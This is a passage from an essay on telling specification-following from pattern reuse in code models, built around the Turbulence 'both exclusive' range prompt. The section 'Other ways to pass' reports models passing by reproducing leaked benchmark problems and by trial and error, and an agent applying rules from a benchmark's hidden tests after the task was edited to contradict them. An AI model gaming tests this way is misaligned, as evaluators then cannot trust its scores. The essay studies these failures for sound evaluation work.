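The first premise is too strong, because people who can reason still make mistakes at particular values. For example, the Turbulence paper says that the software draws two positions for the even-sum question and draws again if 0 < p2 ≤ p1. Taken literally, this rule rejects the pair 8 and 8, which the question's constraint allows, and accepts 5 and 0, which it forbids. The mistake may be only in the paper's description and not in the software. Either way, it doesn't show that the researchers cannot reason about ranges.

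Cognitive scientists usually describe such cases by distinguishing competence from performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky, defines competence as an underlying capacity and performance as the way that capacity shows on a particular occasion. Either can occur without the other. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who performs well only by cheating and a student who knows the material but fails because of anxiety. The paper argues that language model researchers almost always use the distinction to discount successes and rarely to excuse failures. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a related bias, expecting near-perfect scores from a model while ignoring the mistakes that people make on the same task.

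The distinction is a better excuse for some failures than for others. If a model fails one run in twenty and the failures are scattered across neighbouring values, they look like slips. If it writes five wrong programs out of five for one value and fails again when the tester repeats the question, the failures are hard to call slips. Even then, the cause may have little to do with the rule, as with the programs that counted subsets correctly but ran out of memory for large sizes.

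A weaker premise is easier to defend, namely that a model reasoning about a task should not have much more trouble with particular values than a careful programmer would. A tester who relies on this premise needs to know how often careful programmers fail at those values, but Turbulence has no human score for a whole neighbourhood.

### Other ways to pass

A model can also pass without working out what the instruction implies, most simply by using the general formula `lst[a+1:b]`.

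A model can also pass by translating the problem into a familiar form, as some agents did when they wrote Python programs to generate their Brainfuck code. This hardly counts as cheating, because the model has to identify the unusual rule before it can translate it.

A model may also have seen the questions in training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports an extreme case. The researchers gave test questions to four base models, which have been pre-trained but not yet trained to respond to requests, and let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other problems from the same test set, with their published solutions, though none of these were in its input. One included the original's misspelling "examble". ERNIE reproduced 96% of HumanEval this way, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. When the researchers marked every reproduced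 problem as wrong, ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100 to below 4. That correction is harsh, since a model may be able to solve a problem it has memorised, but it shows that the original score is weak evidence of the model's ability to solve the problems.

A model can even follow a rule it has memorized when the instruction contradicts it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites an audit in which the agent Kimi K3.1 stated rules that existed only in a benchmark's hidden tests. When the auditors edited a task to contradict such a rule, the agent kept applying the old one. A pass on the original task would therefore have been no evidence that the agent was following the text.

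Training data can raise a model's score without containing the exact test questions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) studied training examples that state the same task as a test question in different words. Training on them could raise a model's accuracy both on the matching questions and on the rest of the benchmark, but mostly not on related benchmarks. By analogy, exercises about "both exclusive" ranges could help a model with every value in the Turbulence template, yet do nothing for a convention the tester has newly invented. Exposure can have a large effect. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a small model trained on the questions of six benchmarks averaged 53% on them, compared with 42% for the same model trained on other material.

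Finally, an agent that can run code may find the answer by trial and error. It can see what its program does, but it still has to understand the instruction to judge whether the output is right. For example, an agent that runs `lst[0:1]` on `[7, 4, 9]` gets `[7]`, and has to recognise that this is wrong. If the tester also tells it whether each attempt passed, it can pass with much less understanding. An agent that ignores the words "both exclusive" and tries the four possible conventions in random order will pass within three attempts 75% of the time. Testers who allow several attempts should therefore report how many the agent needed.

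### How much one pass should change an opinion

Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, gives a way to put numbers on this. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to be a specification-follower, which works from the text, or a pattern-user, which reproduces common code. After a pass, the rule is:

odds of a follower after the pass = odds before × (chance that a follower passes / chance that a pattern-user passes)

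An example with invented rates shows why the choice of question matters so much. Suppose the odds that a model is a follower rather than a pattern-user start at 1, or 50%. If a follower passes an ordinary question 95% of the time and a pattern-user 90%, a pass raises the odds to 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which is a probability of 51%. On an edge-case question, the follower might still pass 95% of the time but the pattern-user only 5%. A pass then raises the odds to 0.95/0.05, or 19, which is a probability of 95%.

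| Question | Follower passes | Pattern-user passes | Probability of a follower after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| Edge-case | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |

On the ordinary question, a failure is more informative than a pass. It would take 55 independent passes on such questions to raise the probability that the model follows the specification to 95%, the same probability that a single pass on an edge-case question gives.

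Passes within one neighbourhood are not independent, though. A model that knows the general formula will probably pass all 100 instances, so after the first few, further passes provide little evidence about how it reaches its answers.

The 95% also depends on there being only two kinds of model. Suppose a third kind, the recipe-user, has learned to write `lst[a+1:b]` whenever it reads "both exclusive" and passes 95% of the time. If all three kinds are equally likely at first, a pass leaves the follower and the recipe-user at 49% each and the pattern-user at 3%. The pass nearly rules out the half-open habit but doesn't help distinguish reasoning from use of a recipe.

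To distinguish a model that follows the specification from one that relies on a recipe, the tester needs a question that the recipe alone can't answer, such as a request for the largest element in the range, or `None` if the range is empty. Suppose a model that follows the specification passes this question 95% of the time, one that relies on the recipe 20%, and one that copies the common pattern 5%. Passing this question too then raises the probability that the model is following the specification from 49% to 82%.

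*Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, argues that researchers should state their assumptions about capability explicitly and treat a benchmark result as the starting point of an inference. Testers can check some of these assumptions. They can run the default answers through their own tests to see whether a model that relies on common patterns could pass. It is harder to establish how often a model that follows the specification would pass, but the tested model's score on a matched question with the ordinary rule gives a rough idea.

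### Remembered code that looks new

Searching for copied text to detect memorised solutions misses most cases in which a model has remembered what a program does. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, looked for programs that behave like a function in the training data but are written differently.

They compared a target model, which had trained on a set of functions, with a similar reference model that had not, usually an earlier version of the same model. Both received the start of each function, including its name and arguments, and wrote the rest. A coding agent then ran the original and both new versions on about ten inputs. The researchers counted a function as functionally memorised if it met three conditions:

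- the target model's version matched the original's behaviour on at least 80% of the inputs
- its text was not close to the original's
- the reference model's version did not match the behaviour

In one example, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. The target model reproduced its logic in a completely restructured program whose outputs matched the original's on 80% of the inputs, while the reference model's program matched on none.

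Across four models and five programming languages, between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met all three conditions. For the largest model, OLMo-3-32B, text comparison missed 92% of the functions that the behavioural test flagged. The overall rates are low, but they exclude everything the reference model could also write. Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that the rates may also include some false alarms, because the extra training could have made the target model better at programming in general.

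This method could not show how a model came to write `lst[a+1:b]`, because the slice is so short and so close to ordinary Python that a reference model would probably write it too. Memory and reasoning are hardest to tell apart when the correct program is simple, as it is for the "both exclusive" prompt.

In *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?*, Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026) distinguish between deriving a known algorithm from the problem, reconstructing it from what the model has learned, and repeating a stored text almost word for word. They asked 15 models to write 77 well-known algorithms in seven programming languages, and the models' pass rates ranged from 13% to 88%. Pass rates for the same graph algorithm fell by more than 10 percentage points when the graph came as a matrix instead of a list of connections. A model that can use a rule in one format may therefore fail to use it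 in another, so a pass in Python does not guarantee a pass in Rust.

Maveli and colleagues think that the models mostly reconstructed the algorithms. When they compared different models' programs for the same problem, they found no identical pairs, but about 80% of the pairs in a related analysis used the same approach. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the prompt named the algorithm, so models that derived it would also have used the same approach, and two models could have produced different programs by copying different texts. The researchers say that outputs alone cannot fully distinguish reconstruction from derivation.

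### Correct answers with incorrect steps

A tester can learn more by checking intermediate steps. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Complex Logical Instruction Generation* with LogicIFEval, a set of 426 long instructions that models had to carry out in words, without writing or running code. Models had to report the final output and "state trackers", such as how many times they had performed a certain step. The last column below is the share of correct outputs that came with at least one wrong tracker.

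| Model | Correct output | Correct output and trackers | Correct outputs with a wrong tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.4% | 85.0% | 9% |
| o3 | 90.9% | 82.4% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.3% | 69.7% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.7% | 56.6% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 54.2% | 32.4% | 40% |

These models are from 2025 or earlier, so the levels are out of date. The gap between the columns is still interesting, because a test of outputs alone would have counted all these cases as successes.

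A wrong tracker may have a cause other than guessing, as one of the published instructions suggests. Under that instruction, the model must sort a list from largest to smallest, then add each number to a running total and put it in a bag. Whenever the total falls below 0, the model must remove the smallest number from the bag and subtract it from the total. The output is how many numbers are left in the bag, and one tracker is the largest number of items the bag ever held.

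For `[5, -2, -4]`, the total goes from 5 to 3 to −1, so the model removes −4. The output is 2 and the tracker is 3. Because the numbers arrive in descending order, the newest number in the bag is always the smallest. A model could notice this and skip any number that would push the total below 0. It would get the right output, but it might report the tracker as 2 because −4 never enters the bag. That model would have reasoned more than the instruction required but followed it less closely. Many wrong trackers are probably counting mistakes, though.

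Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, found a wider gap. They gave models a rule for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked for every step as well as the sum. On 100 pairs of five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B got 90 sums right but gave a correct sequence of steps for only 24 of them. The model could already add, so it did not need the supplied rule to reach the right sum. The rule and ordinary addition always give the same result, so none of the 100 pairs was a discriminating input.

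### Correct programs for misstated tasks

A few good exam questions are usually enough to test whether a person understands a concept, because people tend to misunderstand concepts in familiar ways and teachers know which questions reveal those misunderstandings. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that such exams are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways. If they don't, a model could answer all those questions correctly and still lack the concept. One remedy is to test the same understanding in a different way, for example by asking the model to state exactly what a correct program must do.

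Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, asked agents to do this for 581 programming contest problems. For each problem, the agents had to define the valid inputs and correct outputs in a formal specification, which is written in a logical language that a computer can check. Suppose the task is to find the first position of a number in a sorted list. A specification that requires only that the number be at the returned position is too weak. For 20 in `[10, 20, 20, 20, 30]`, it would accept position 3, even though 20 first appears at position 1.

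OpenAI's gpt5.3-codex wrote a correct specification for 58% of the problems. The researchers then looked at 187 problems it had specified incorrectly, where every input had a single correct output and results for ordinary programs were available. The model had solved 153 of these (82%) in Python. It was also poor at judging its own specifications, accepting 49 of 191 faulty ones as correct.

A model can write a program that passes its tests and still misstate the requirements when asked for them formally. This counts against treating a pass as proof of full comprehension, but there are also more ordinary explanations. A specification has to define which inputs are valid, while a contest program can assume that they are. The specification language is also much less familiar than Python. And the standard was strict, since a specification failed if it gave even one wrong verdict in an average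 of more than 200 tests. Many good programmers could write the Python program but not the formal specification, and we wouldn't normally say that they didn't understand the problem.

For an edge-case instruction, a comprehension check is fairer than a formal specification. If the model writes `lst[1:1]` and also explains that no position lies between 0 and 1, it is less likely to have succeeded by following a learned recipe, though it may have learned the explanation along with the recipe.

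### Can any number of passes establish a rule?

There is a philosophical reason to doubt it. Saul Kripke, in his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, imagined someone who has never added a number as large as 57. All of this person's past sums fit addition, but they also fit an invented operation called "quus":

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

The past sums do not determine whether the person meant "plus" or "quus". Barman and colleagues apply this to language models, arguing that success on any finite set of questions, even unusual ones, does not establish that a model has acquired the rule. Turbulence has a simple version of this problem because its numbers have at most three digits. A model that treated "both exclusive" correctly up to position 999 but as half-open from 1,000 onwards would get a perfect score.

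This doubt concerns the model more than the program it writes. If the tester asks for a function that takes the start and end as arguments, and the model returns `lst[a+1:b]`, anyone can see from that line that the function works for every permitted pair. But they can't tell from it what the model will write for the next prompt.

Kripke's argument also applies to people, so it is not a reason to deny comprehension to models alone. The solution he found in Wittgenstein is that rule-following depends on a shared practice. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) explains that the criteria have to be public because a purely private standard could not distinguish being right from seeming right. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) adds that rules are models of the consistencies we observe in behaviour and do not produce it. If this is correct, comprehension may be nothing more than reliable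 behaviour across new cases, and a model that keeps correctly applying "both exclusive" would then understand the phrase.

Barman and colleagues reply first that other people continually correct a speaker, while a model in a benchmark is scored only against a fixed record of old judgements. This seems to be an objection to fixed benchmarks rather than to models, since a tester can keep writing new questions. Their second, more serious reply is that a shared practice determines which answers are correct but does not show what capacity produces them. That matters for prediction, because a recipe and an ability to work out new rules give the same answers today but may give different ones when the convention changes.

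### When the obstacle is something other than reasoning

*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2025) provides the best experimental case for giving models more credit. It studies letter puzzles in which a model is told that `a b c d` becomes `a b c e` and must work out what `i j k l` becomes. The answer is `i j k m`, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. In the altered version, the prompt supplies a shuffled alphabet, which changes the next letter. Earlier studies found that GPT models did badly on this version, and critics concluded that the models solved the normal puzzles by imitating their training data.

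Webb and colleagues suspected that the models had trouble with counting instead. GPT-4 solved only 22% of the altered puzzles on its own. When it could write and run code, it was about as accurate as human participants. When the researchers told the version with code not to use it, accuracy fell to 22.5%, so the improvement came from running code. In a separate check, GPT-4 correctly identified the distance between two letters of the shuffled alphabet only 11% of the time.

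GPT-4 used the code to convert letters into their positions, which nobody had told it to do. The code did not solve the analogies. GPT-4's errors also resembled people's, since 38% followed a different but valid rule, compared with 39% of human errors.

A critic could object that the model only turned an unfamiliar puzzle into a familiar one about numbers, but Webb and colleagues reply that people also solve new problems by relating them to ones they know. Their reply is convincing as long as the model works out the translation from the rule in the prompt. They limit their conclusion to analogies and accept that models may rely on something like retrieval in other kinds of reasoning.

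The study is mainly a reason to be careful when interpreting failures, since a model may reason well and still fail because the task also requires something else, such as counting. That explanation is weaker for the "both exclusive" prompt, because Python does the counting and the model only has to write the two correct numbers.

The study also blurs the contrast between recipes and reasoning. The slice `lst[a+1:b]` translates an unusual rule into familiar notation. When the rule changes, a model that has memorised this translation will fail unless it can also produce new ones. People who define comprehension as reliable behaviour and people who want evidence of an inner process should therefore agree that the next test is a new rule that no known recipe covers. They disagree mainly about what to conclude if the model keeps passing.

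### What each pattern of passes supports

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) examines what justifies linking one benchmark-based claim to another. For edge-case instructions, each broader claim needs evidence beyond what the narrower one required.

| Pattern of passes | Claim it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| One pass on discriminating inputs | The model followed this rule here | Luck, a recipe or a published answer |
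| Repeated passes on the same instance | The model reliably follows the rule for these values | A recipe or a published answer |
| Passes across a neighbourhood, including its boundary values | The model applies this convention throughout the tested range | A general recipe |
| Passes on new templates where the usual recipe fails | The model can work out what this rule implies | Practice on similar exercises |
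| Passes with several newly invented conventions and altered languages | The model can follow unfamiliar specifications in code | Skills that are specific to programming |

How far down the table a tester needs to go depends on the purpose of the test. A company whose editor fills in the ends of ranges needs to go only as far as the third row. The fourth and fifth rows matter if the prompts may contain rules that nobody has anticipated, and the questions for those rows should be newer than the model.

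No row of the table supports the claim that the model reasons in general. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that people who hear that a model can reason will interpret the word as they would for a person, and assume that the model has related abilities too. There is some evidence that, for people, tests with number sequences, syllogisms and analogies measure what we mean by reasoning. Researchers still have to establish this for models.

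According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), scores on a test of reasoning should correlate with scores on other reasoning tests, should not correlate with scores on tests of unrelated things, and should predict how well a model does later. For edge-case instructions, researchers could take models with equal scores on ordinary programming questions and check whether those that handle unusual rules better also do better on altered analogies or unfamiliar logic. The Turbulence studies did not make this comparison. A perfect score on all 60 templates would be good evidence that a model handles short Python tasks reliably across the tested values, but it would not show how well the model reasons about anything else.
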